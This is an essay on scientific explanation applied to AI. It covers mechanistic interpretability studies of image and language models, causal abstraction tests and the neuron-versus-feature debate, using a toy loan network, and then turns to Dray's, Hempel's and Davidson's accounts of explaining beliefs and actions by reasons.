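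Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this account to neural networks. The entities are units, connections and larger groups of them. The activities are the operations they perform, such as summing weighted inputs and replacing negative sums with zero. Rabiza assumes that units are abstractions of parts of the hardware, and so sets aside the objection that networks have no real causes.

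The organisation matters as much as the parts. If we keep h1 and h2 but reverse the signs of their output weights, the score becomes −2·h1 + 3·h2 + 1. The refused applicant then scores 7 and the reference applicant −5, the reverse of their original scores. A list of what each unit responds to would be the same for both networks.

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that we explain a capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities, not by finding a law that covers it. An assembly line, for example, can make a complicated product because it divides the work into tasks that almost anyone can do, and doing them in the right order produces the product. Cummins later pointed out that psychologists call many of their best-established regularities "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips form "ga" usually report hearing "da". A general statement of the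 effect covers every instance, but the effect itself still needs explaining. The same is true of the finding that GPT-4 decodes likely sentences better than unlikely ones, and arguably of scaling laws.

Cummins thought that an analysis explains more if the component capacities are much simpler than the original one and different in kind, and if much of the original capacity comes from how they are organised. For example, saying that a model has a part for naming state capitals does not explain how the model names them.

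Mechanists add that an explanation must identify the parts of the system responsible for a process. We can break long multiplication into single-digit products and carries, and this analysis may fit how a person calculates even if no region of the brain handles carries. Mechanists consider the analysis a sketch until someone shows what in the system performs each step.

### Taking a network apart

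Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers should study large networks the way biologists study organisms. Its main example, which Rabiza also uses, is an investigation of the image classifier InceptionV1 that Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2020 and 2021.

The researchers started from the phenomenon that some units in an early layer respond strongly to curves. They then decomposed the network. For each unit in the first five layers, they generated the image that activated it most, and they sorted the units into families that respond to edges, lines, colour contrasts or curves. To find the operations that lead to curve detection, they traced the weights from the curve detectors back to the input. They found that units for edges at particular angles feed units for short lines, which feed the curve detectors.

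A rival hypothesis was that the units recognised a fixed set of curved objects, not curves in general. To test this, the researchers showed the units artificial curves, and they responded whatever the colour or filling. Finally, one of the researchers recomposed the mechanism by setting the weights of an artificial curve circuit by hand. This circuit responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences.

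The hand-built circuit shows that the algorithm is enough to produce the responses, but the trained network could work differently. The best evidence of how it works comes from intervening on its parts. If the description is right, switching off a line detector should weaken the curve detectors it feeds without affecting the others.

Kästner and Crook think this slow work answers questions that a single XAI method cannot. In 2021 researchers found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights important pixels would highlight the label but not explain why the label outweighed the apple. The researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Their finding explains the mistake and lets us predict similar ones.

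One objection is that nobody could explain a model with hundreds of billions of weights this way. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur throughout a network and that a useful explanation can stop well above the level of single weights. Another objection is that biologists do not understand the brain either. Kästner and Crook answer that AI researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly. Both replies are fair reasons to try, but they do not show that the attempt will succeed. The curve circuit covers an early stage of an old image classifier and does not explain any of its classifications.

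### Explanations inside networks

Research of this kind goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define it by four conditions on the explanations that it produces:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network, and not the random draw or other software around it.
- Ontic: it refers to real entities in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to phenomenon, and does not merely cite a correlation or a law.
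- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

These conditions exclude much of what other XAI researchers do. The weights in a LIME explanation belong to a surrogate model, so they are not entities in the network. The topological explanation of why one hidden unit cannot separate two classes does not describe a causal chain.

The companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. A network that does well on new examples must have learned some structure in its training data. The paper uses the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of how the network computes its outputs from what it has learned to represent. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that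 its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

In Craver's ontic sense, networks contain explanations of their outputs. But a second copy of a network would match every activation without helping anyone understand the network. The paper therefore also requires an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. Whether such a short and faithful account exists for a large model is an empirical question. The paper conjectures that humans can understand the algorithms behind a network's successes on new data, and concedes that the project is hopeless without this assumption. It also allows that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

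### How a language model planned a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. In one case, they asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces one word at a time, so it might have improvised, as the researchers expected, with the rhyme affecting only the last word. It might also have chosen a rhyme in advance and built the line around it.

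The model has two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Between them, MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with hidden units like h1, usually called neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the team looked for the parts by training a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Only a few features are active at any one position, and people can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

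The replacement model does not cover the attention layers, so for each text the researchers copied the attention patterns from the original model. It also reproduces the original imperfectly, so they added error terms, which have no interpretation, to make up the difference. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, removed the features that contributed little, and grouped the remaining features that had similar meanings.

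In the resulting diagram, the important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. The final "it" of the first line activated features for words with that ending, which activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the word "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line. They also contributed to the earlier word "like", through features that are active before comparisons.

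The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the diagram by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the last word changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other position. They also activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the lines ended in the activated word. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote of a "peaceful night", but with the "green" feature active it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

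The suppression is the best evidence about the original couplet, because it removes something that was active when the model wrote the line. Activating "green" shows that activity at the line break can control the ending, but not that it did so in the original poem. Patching has the same limitation, since it can activate dormant pathways. Some of the other checks could not have failed, because the team's method of intervening guarantees that certain features change as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the words the model writes.

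By Cummins's standard, saying that a "rabbit" feature makes the word "rabbit" more likely explains little. The organisation of the features is more informative, because features for candidate words are active a whole line before the chosen word appears and shape the words in between.

The study does not establish how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. Across all kinds of text, the method gave them satisfying insight in about a quarter of the cases they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in the successful cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

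### Testing a simple account against a network

A diagram with a few boxes leaves out nearly everything in a model, so we need a way to tell whether it is a true simplification. Since 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed a formal test called causal abstraction. We write the simple account as a small causal model and map each of its variables to some of the network's activations. We then take two inputs. We run the small model on the first input, but give one variable the value it would have had for the second. We also run the network on the first input, and patch the corresponding activations with their values from the second. If the outputs agree for every variable and every pair of inputs, the simple account is a causal abstraction of the network.

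Here are four applicants to the loan network:

| Income | Debt | h1 | h2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Refuse |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Approve |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Approve |

Suppose someone proposes that the network checks two conditions, whether income exceeds debt and whether debt exceeds 2, and refuses the loan only if the first is false and the second is true. This gives the right decision for all four applicants. To test whether it describes the mechanism, we map the first condition to h1 and the second to h2, and count any value above 0 as true. We then copy h1 = 1 from the third applicant to the first. If the proposal were right, the network would now approve the loan, because the first condition is true. But the network's score is 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, so it still refuses.

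There are 24 possible swaps among these applicants, and the two models agree on 20 of them, or about 83%. The disagreements reveal a real fault in the account. An applicant with income 5 and debt 4 has exactly these hidden values, 1 and 2, and the network refuses the loan although the proposed rule would approve it. The account ignores the amounts, which affect the network's decision, so it is behaviourally faithful only for a lucky choice of applicants.

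Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Their simple account was that the model first identifies the state and then the capital. When they replaced the features for Texas with the features for California, taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step account predicts this result, but the result does not rule out a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps, and the researchers found evidence of one.

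How strict the test is depends on which mappings it allows. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can map any algorithm onto any neural network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They also achieved perfect agreement between an algorithm and language models that had random weights and could not do the task. In such a case, the computation attributed to the network happens in the mapping. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, but they then need a reason to believe that the network represents things in a simple way.

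### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even a good match may not be the only one. Most people would say that the loan network keeps the same mechanism when we double h1's input weights and halve its output weight, since h1 then merely measures the surplus of income over debt in half-units. But other networks with the same outputs work differently. We can replace h1 with a unit that measures the shortfall, and connect income and debt directly to the score:

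- g = max(0, debt − income)
- score = 2·income − 2·debt + 2·g − 3·h2 + 1

The two networks agree on every applicant, with the refused applicant again scoring −5 and the reference applicant 7. But the refused applicant fails to activate a unit for surplus in the original network, and activates a unit for shortfall in the new one.

Nobody could tell from the decisions which network the bank uses, but an engineer could find out with one intervention. For the refused applicant, setting h1 to 0 in the original network changes nothing, because h1 is already 0, while setting g to 0 in the other network lowers the score from −5 to −7.

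Examining a network's internals does not always identify a single mechanism behind its behaviour. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, which kept the networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits within one network that each reproduced its behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started instead from algorithms and looked for matching activations, they found that more than one algorithm matched the same network, and that one algorithm matched different sets of activations. These candidates met the criteria that researchers use on larger models, where nobody can list the alternatives.

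Some of this variety is harmless. A network may contain spare circuits, just as a person has two kidneys that can each clean the blood. Contradictory accounts are more troubling. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two studies of networks that had learned the multiplication rules of mathematical groups, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) seemed to have valid explanations of the same model, but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Wilson Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed, which suggests that the conflict in this case was a sign of unfinished work. They could prove lower bounds on the accuracy of many such networks from their fuller account, but got no useful bounds from the earlier ones.

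Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if we only want to predict and control the model. That seems right for an engineer who wants to stop a bad output, but it does not help someone who wants to know what produced the output, since two incompatible accounts of that cannot both be true. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that a network's ur-explanation is unique. Even if so, researchers still need a way to recognise that explanation.

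### Neurons or features

An analysis also depends on what researchers count as a part. Researchers turned from neurons to learned features because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that unrelated concepts share neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

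The features found in a network depend on the method used to find them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network in which Cammarata and colleagues had studied curves, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the series of single neurons. By 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams were getting different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection to God. Explanations that use such features may therefore fail the condition that they refer to real entities, since some of the features may owe more to the autoencoder than to the network being studied.

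In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, argued that the turn away from neurons had been a mistake. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one concept and generalised from it. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, whereas he had once found almost none that were.

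Cammarata studied the open language model Qwen3-32B by looking separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures are not comparable. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new work on GPT-2 XL itself, in which he interpreted about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times.

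Such percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits, and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's definition too loose and thinks several of his examples still mix concepts, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. People can find something in common between almost any two things if they try hard enough, so a label like "V shapes" is worth most if it predicts the neuron's responses to images that nobody used in choosing the label.

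Cammarata's colleagues have run tests of this kind on language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, since random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject. More impressively, models used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

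In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron therefore has a single function when described by its output, even though the questions that activate it are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

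Finding neurons doesn't require training a second network, so there are no error terms. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits made of neurons. These results make neurons suitable parts for a mechanistic explanation, but don't show that they are the only right parts. For some questions, a concept that several neurons represent jointly may be a better unit, as the series of curve detectors suggests.

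### How far down to go

The parts of a mechanism are usually mechanisms themselves. Machamer, Darden and Craver held that explanations "bottom out" at parts that a field treats as unproblematic. A neuroscientist can stop at molecules without going on to quarks. For the loan network, most people would be happy to stop at addition and multiplication, but an engineer who suspects a memory fault would have to go on to the voltages.

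The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study an information-processing system: what it computes and why (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and its physical machinery (the implementation level). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that researchers already know essentially everything about a network's implementation, down to each multiplication. They want an explanation at the higher levels, and they can choose how much detail to include. Rabiza leaves that choice to practical considerations and the interests of the people who need the explanation. This is sensible, provided the explanation still passes tests such as swapping activations at the chosen level.

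The choice remains difficult even if every neuron has a clear meaning. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions nearly as good. The test kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, the same increase as in the experiments of Tigges and colleagues. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

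Nobody can follow a chain of causes with 286,000 links, even if each link is clear. Grouping the parts and leaving out those with little effect, as Lindsey and colleagues did, helps answer a question like "Why 'rabbit'?" But the omissions matter when the question is whether anything else in the model contributed. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that we may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that detects pointed objects could have a quite different role when another neuron is also active, and describing each neuron on its own would not reveal that role.

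## Explaining beliefs and judgements by reasons

Suppose a human loan officer judges that an applicant is a bad risk, and someone asks her why. The questioner wants to know what she counted against the applicant, such as a missed payment on an earlier loan, not how the mechanism of her brain produced the judgement. Philosophers call this kind of answer a reason explanation. In the 1950s and 1960s they argued about whether it is a distinct kind of explanation or a covering-law explanation with the laws left out. They mostly discussed the actions of historical figures, but their arguments also apply to beliefs.

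### The thing to do

In the summer of 1688, Louis XIV of France stopped putting military pressure on Holland, and William of Orange went on to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and explained it by reconstructing his thinking. Louis was annoyed with his ally, James II of England, for refusing his help. He also calculated that an invasion would plunge England into a long civil war, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure.

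William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), used this example to argue that historians can explain actions without laws. On his view, Trevelyan's account explains the decision because it shows that withdrawing would have been the thing to do if the situation had been as Louis saw it. The historian appraises the action only in light of the agent's own beliefs, aims and principles, even when the beliefs are wrong, as Louis's were about England, or the aims and principles seem strange or repugnant. The explanation is complete when the action makes sense given all of these. Louis need not have gone through the argument in his head, as long as he would have given something like it if asked. The historian must still base the reconstruction on evidence. To see a problem as the politician Disraeli saw it, a historian reads his letters, dispatches and speeches, and a new letter can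 show that the reconstruction was wrong.

Covering-law theorists replied that such explanations tacitly rely on laws. In an earlier chapter of the book, *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, Dray asks what the law would be. A historian could say that Louis died unpopular because his policies harmed French interests, and still deny that rulers who ignore their subjects' interests always become unpopular. If we weaken "always" to "usually", the historian may accept the law, but it is then doubtful whether it explains Louis's case, since it also allows for rulers who stay popular. Hempel's statistical model partly answers this doubt by counting a law as explanatory if it makes the outcome very likely, but historians can seldom say how likely an outcome was.

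Dray also thought that reason explanations rely on principles of action rather than laws. A principle of action has the form "in a situation of this type, the thing to do is x". One person who fails to do x refutes the law that everyone does x, but the principle can hold even if many people fail to do x, and it still explains the actions of those who follow it. The same sentence can express a law or a principle. Trevelyan wrote that it was no wonder King William, with his weak lungs, lived outside smoky London when he could. This may express the law that anyone with weak lungs would have done so, or the principle that anyone sensible would have.

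### Hempel's missing premise

Dray's schema for explaining why an agent A did x is:

- A was in a situation of type C.
- In a situation of type C, the thing to do is x.
- Therefore, A did x.

Hempel objected that the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that x would have been the fitting thing for A to do, but people often fail to do what is fitting. His own version adds a premise about A and replaces the principle with a generalisation about how people behave:

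- A was in a situation of type C.
- A was a rational agent.
- Rational agents always do x in situations of that type.
- Therefore, A did x.

This is a covering-law explanation. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) compares Dray's account with an earlier version of this explanation, in which the generalisation is only that a rational agent will probably do x. That makes the explanation inductive-statistical, so it must use the narrowest reference class known to affect the probability. If we know that A had not slept for two days, we need to know how often sleepless people act rationally.

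Dray could reply that nobody doubted that Louis withdrew. Hempel assumes that an explanation must give grounds for expecting the event, which is part of the theory that Dray rejects. But another form of the objection does not depend on this assumption. Hempel quotes the philosopher John Passmore, who pointed out that a consideration can be a good reason for an action without having influenced the person who did it. If Louis never thought about a civil war in England, the prospect of one does not explain his decision, however well it would have justified it. Whether Trevelyan's account explains the withdrawal therefore depends on whether Louis was inclined to see withdrawing as the thing to do.

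There may also be no single rational choice. Hempel imagines drawing one ball from either of two urns. One contains platinum and lead balls and the other gold and silver, in unknown proportions. The values of platinum, gold, silver and lead are in the ratio 1000 : 100 : 10 : 1. Someone following a cautious rule would compare the worst possible outcomes and choose the urn with gold and silver, while someone following an optimistic rule would compare the best and choose the one with platinum and lead. Neither rule is clearly irrational, so we can't explain someone's choice by saying that it was the rational one. Hempel accepted that his own schema has the same difficulty until we say which rule we mean by "rational".

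*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021), an essay on Dray's book, argues that his fear of letting laws back into historical explanation slowed the development of his more fruitful ideas. This seems fair, since his account of how a historian fits beliefs, aims and principles to an action is useful whether or not a law is also involved.

### Belief as a disposition

Hempel's schema needs "rational" and "believes" to describe people and not merely to praise them. Hempel therefore treated belief as a broadly dispositional property, like being magnetic. To say that Henry believes the streets are slushy is to imply many statements about what he would do in various circumstances. Hempel called them symptom statements. Two of them might be:

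- If Henry is being honest and says that the streets are slushy, he believes that they are.
- If Henry believes that the streets are slushy, and he is going out and wants dry feet, he puts on galoshes.

Either statement could pass for part of the definition of "believes". Together they imply that if Henry honestly says the streets are slushy, is going out, and wants dry feet, he puts on galoshes. We could watch Henry and find this false, so the two statements cannot both be true by definition. "He put on galoshes because he believed the streets were slushy" is therefore informative, because it connects what Henry did with what he would say and much else he would do.

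The second statement mentions what Henry wants, and a fuller version would mention more of his beliefs, such as that galoshes keep feet dry. A want alone doesn't determine what Henry will do either. If he wants a drink of water, he will accept the glass in front of him only if he believes it contains water. We can therefore use behaviour to test only combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, an officer who refuses a loan may expect a default and want to avoid losses, or expect repayment and want to meet a quota of refusals. Hempel thought beliefs could still be known, because we often have separate evidence about either the belief or the goal. If we have good reason to think the officer wants to tell the truth, we can ask her what she believes.

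This way of finding out what people believe creates a problem for Hempel. If we work out Henry's beliefs and goals by assuming that he acts rationally on them, nothing he does could show that he is irrational, so the premise that he is a rational agent would be empty. Hempel replied that we sometimes keep our view of a person's beliefs and goals and give up the assumption that they acted rationally. People overlook facts they plainly know, forget part of what they are trying to achieve, or make mistakes in reasoning, especially when they are tired or rushed.

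It is hard to say which of an agent's beliefs an explanation by reasons may use. Someone who believes that seven and five make twelve presumably also believes that seven speckled hens and five more make twelve, even if they have never thought about it. But nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Hempel found it puzzling where to draw the line and suggested considering only what the agent consciously took into account. He applied this to Otto von Bismarck, who in 1870 shortened a telegram from the Prussian king to provoke France into war and later set out his reasons in his memoirs. Even this unusually full record doesn't explain why the idea of editing the telegram occurred to him, and it leaves out alternatives that he must have considered.

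Hempel describes an experiment in which Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel had people choose between gambles for small amounts of money. The choices fitted the hypothesis that people maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But the values and probabilities that made the hypothesis fit were not simply the amounts of money and the true odds, and the participants did not know them. If the hypothesis is right, attitudes that people cannot report can explain their choices as well as attitudes they can report.

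### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants to a bank default on their loans, so the prior probability of default is 0.2. Of the 20 who default, 16 have missed a payment on an earlier loan, as have 8 of the 80 who repay. A missed payment is eight times as likely for an applicant who will default (80%) as for one who will repay (10%). An officer called Ines learns that an applicant has missed a payment. Of the 24 such applicants in every 100, 16 default, so the probability of default is now 16/24, or about 0.67. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 8 are 2 to 1.

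Both schemas also apply to this case. Under Dray's schema, Ines assigned 0.67 because she had this evidence and 0.67 is the probability one should assign on it. Under Hempel's, she assigned 0.67 because she was rational and any rational person with this evidence assigns 0.67.

Suppose that Ines's colleague Marco knows the same figures but does not use them. He guesses 0.67 because the applicant looks nervous. The figures give both of them an excellent reason for this estimate, but only Ines holds it for that reason. Epistemologists call the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation.

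Neither schema distinguishes Marco from Ines. Dray's premises are true of both. So are Hempel's, if Marco normally reasons well, and they correctly imply that he assigned 0.67, but they would give a false account of how he reached that estimate. Hempel could say that Marco was not rational at that moment, but we could find that out only by learning how he reached his estimate, which is what the explanation was supposed to show. Hempel's schema therefore has the same gap that Passmore found in Dray's.

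The best-known proposal for closing this gap comes from an essay Davidson first published in 1963, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He observed that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. He argued that when we say someone acted because of a reason, the "because" is causal. An agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and the pair explains the action only if it caused the action. Similarly, the missed payment explains Ines's estimate because learning about it caused her to make that estimate.

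Woodward's account of causation suggests a test. If we change the figures so that a missed payment is only twice as likely among people who default as among people who don't, the odds of default become 1 to 2, and the probability is about 0.33. Ines would lower her estimate to 0.33, while Marco would still say 0.67.

On this view, a causal link is necessary but not sufficient. Davidson describes a man who wants to break a pot and believes that stamping on the floor will do it. He stamps and the pot survives, but the noise makes a bystander swear, and the man is so offended that he swings round and knocks the pot over. His desire and belief caused him to break the pot, but he broke it by accident. The same can happen with beliefs. The missed payment might fluster an officer so much that she reads her estimate from the wrong file, which happens to say 0.67. Changing the figures would expose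 this case too, because her estimate would not fall to 0.33. Nobody has shown that such tests catch every case. Davidson had hoped to state conditions that guarantee an action is intentional, but he later concluded that this was impossible without using the notion of intention.

### Causes without strict laws

Davidson's claim that reasons are causes leaves a role for Hempel's laws, because Davidson agreed that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two. But a law covers events only as described in certain terms, and one event has many descriptions. A man who comes home and flips a switch also turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view he has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. In the same way, Ines's learning about the missed payment is an event in her brain. The strict law that connects it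 with her estimate uses the vocabulary of physics, and we can know that learning about the payment caused her estimate without knowing that law. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event is also a physical event, and anomalous because no strict laws cover events described in mental terms.

Davidson's argument that there are no such laws starts from how we interpret people. Suppose that someone points out to sea and says "There's a whale", and we know that the animal is not a mammal. She may have mistaken it for a mammal, or she may use the word "whale" for large fish as well. To decide, we have to interpret the rest of what she says and does, looking for a pattern in which she is mostly consistent and reasonable. Physics does not use these standards, so Davidson saw no reason to expect that its vocabulary could express them. He imagined a talking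 machine, Art, that we could take apart and examine. Even if we knew how Art worked, we would still have to interpret it, and we would know no more about what it meant than we do about what human speakers mean. If that is right, a complete description of a system's mechanism does not by itself settle what the system believes.

Looser laws might still provide the kind of explanation Hempel wanted. Davidson tests this with the example of Ada, who wants the cube root of 729 and presses 7, 2, 9 and the cube-root button on her calculator. The law would be that when Ada wants something and believes that an action will get it for her, she performs the action. This is not even usually true, because at any time people have some reason to do countless things and do almost none of them. As a statistical explanation, citing Ada's want and belief is therefore hardly better than explaining four heads in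 a row by saying that it happens now and then. Yet her want and belief explain her action very well, and Davidson concludes that this is because they caused her to press the buttons.

We could make the law more accurate by adding conditions, such as that Ada wants nothing else more, but the more conditions we add, the closer the law comes to describing only one person at one time. Hempel's account is more likely to work for beliefs than for actions. Ada can't do everything she has some reason to do, because doing one thing can prevent her from doing another, but she can believe many things at once. Nearly everyone who looks out at heavy rain comes to believe that it is raining, so a statistical law could meet Hempel's standard for explaining that belief.

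In *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, Sayre-McCord (1989) raises a problem for Davidson. If the laws apply to Ines's brain event only under its physical description, the fact that it was a belief about a missed payment seems to make no difference to what it caused. This worry is less serious on Woodward's account, because the belief's content does make a difference. When the figures change, what Ines believes about them changes, and her estimate changes as a result.

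Sayre-McCord argues mainly against the view that reasons cannot be causes. In his example, Isolde slips out of her room unnoticed. Suppose she wanted most to be alone with Tristan and believed that slipping out was the best way to do so. If she had not even tried to leave, we would conclude that we were wrong about what she wanted or believed. Her reasons and her action therefore seem to be connected by meaning. Some philosophers inferred that the connection needed no law and could not be causal, since a cause and its effect are supposed to be logically independent. Gunnar Schumann's *An anti-causal theory of action as basis for historical explanations* also defends the view that explanations of actions are not causal.

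Sayre-McCord accepts that the connection is partly a matter of meaning, but he says this is because we define wants and beliefs functionally, by what they do. Things defined this way can still be causes. A sleeping pill is by definition something that tends to send people to sleep, yet the pill someone took last night may well have caused them to fall asleep. He adds that the natural sciences also use functional explanations, and that the covering-law model fits those no better. Its failure in psychology would then be a fault in the model, not evidence that people need a special kind of explanation.

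This is a good answer to the claim that reasons can't be causes, but it is less convincing as an argument against laws. Sayre-McCord makes the connection certain by considering only wants and beliefs that are active at the time, and by counting a state as one of these only if it combines with the others to produce an intention. But a belief also shows in what people say, what surprises them and what else they conclude. Whether these occur together is an empirical matter, as Hempel's symptom statements show. Reason explanations therefore seem to rely on some generalisations about people, though much looser ones than Hempel had in mind.

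### Whether the reasons must be good

Dray's idea that explaining something by reasons involves appraising it outlasted his schema. The philosopher John McDowell held that beliefs and desires belong in a special sort of explanation, which makes things intelligible by showing that they are roughly as they rationally ought to be. Davidson thought that we can't attribute beliefs and desires to people without finding them largely rational and consistent. If either is right, explaining a belief by reasons always involves judging how good those reasons are, and no natural science does anything similar.

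This view looks more obvious than it is because the word "reason" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action according to a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which guide an agent who takes them to favour it. An earlier *Reasons for Action* (2009) in the same encyclopedia gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and someone has talked him into the superstition that this will destroy them. We understand why he does it, but no normative reason favours it.

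Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, argues that even bad reasoning can explain. One of his examples is an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro. They showed people four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they had to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Most people chose only the A. We can explain their choice by supposing that their reasoning is flawed in that they infer an even number from an A, but do not infer from an odd number that there is no A.

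Another example is a wishful thinker who believes that if p is true then q is true, very much wants q to be false, and concludes that p is false. In a third case, from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30% between neighbouring regions, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. Villagers could see the differences in infant deaths, but most mothers copied their neighbours.

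Grüne-Yanoff replaces the demand for rationality with a demand for intelligibility. The explanation must contain a rule that leads from the person's attitudes to the belief or intention. The rule must be general, but it must not lead to every conclusion, because a rule that fits anything a person might think explains nothing. These requirements apply to the person giving the explanation, whereas norms of rationality apply to the person reasoning. On this view, reason explanations need regularities just as explanations in physics do.

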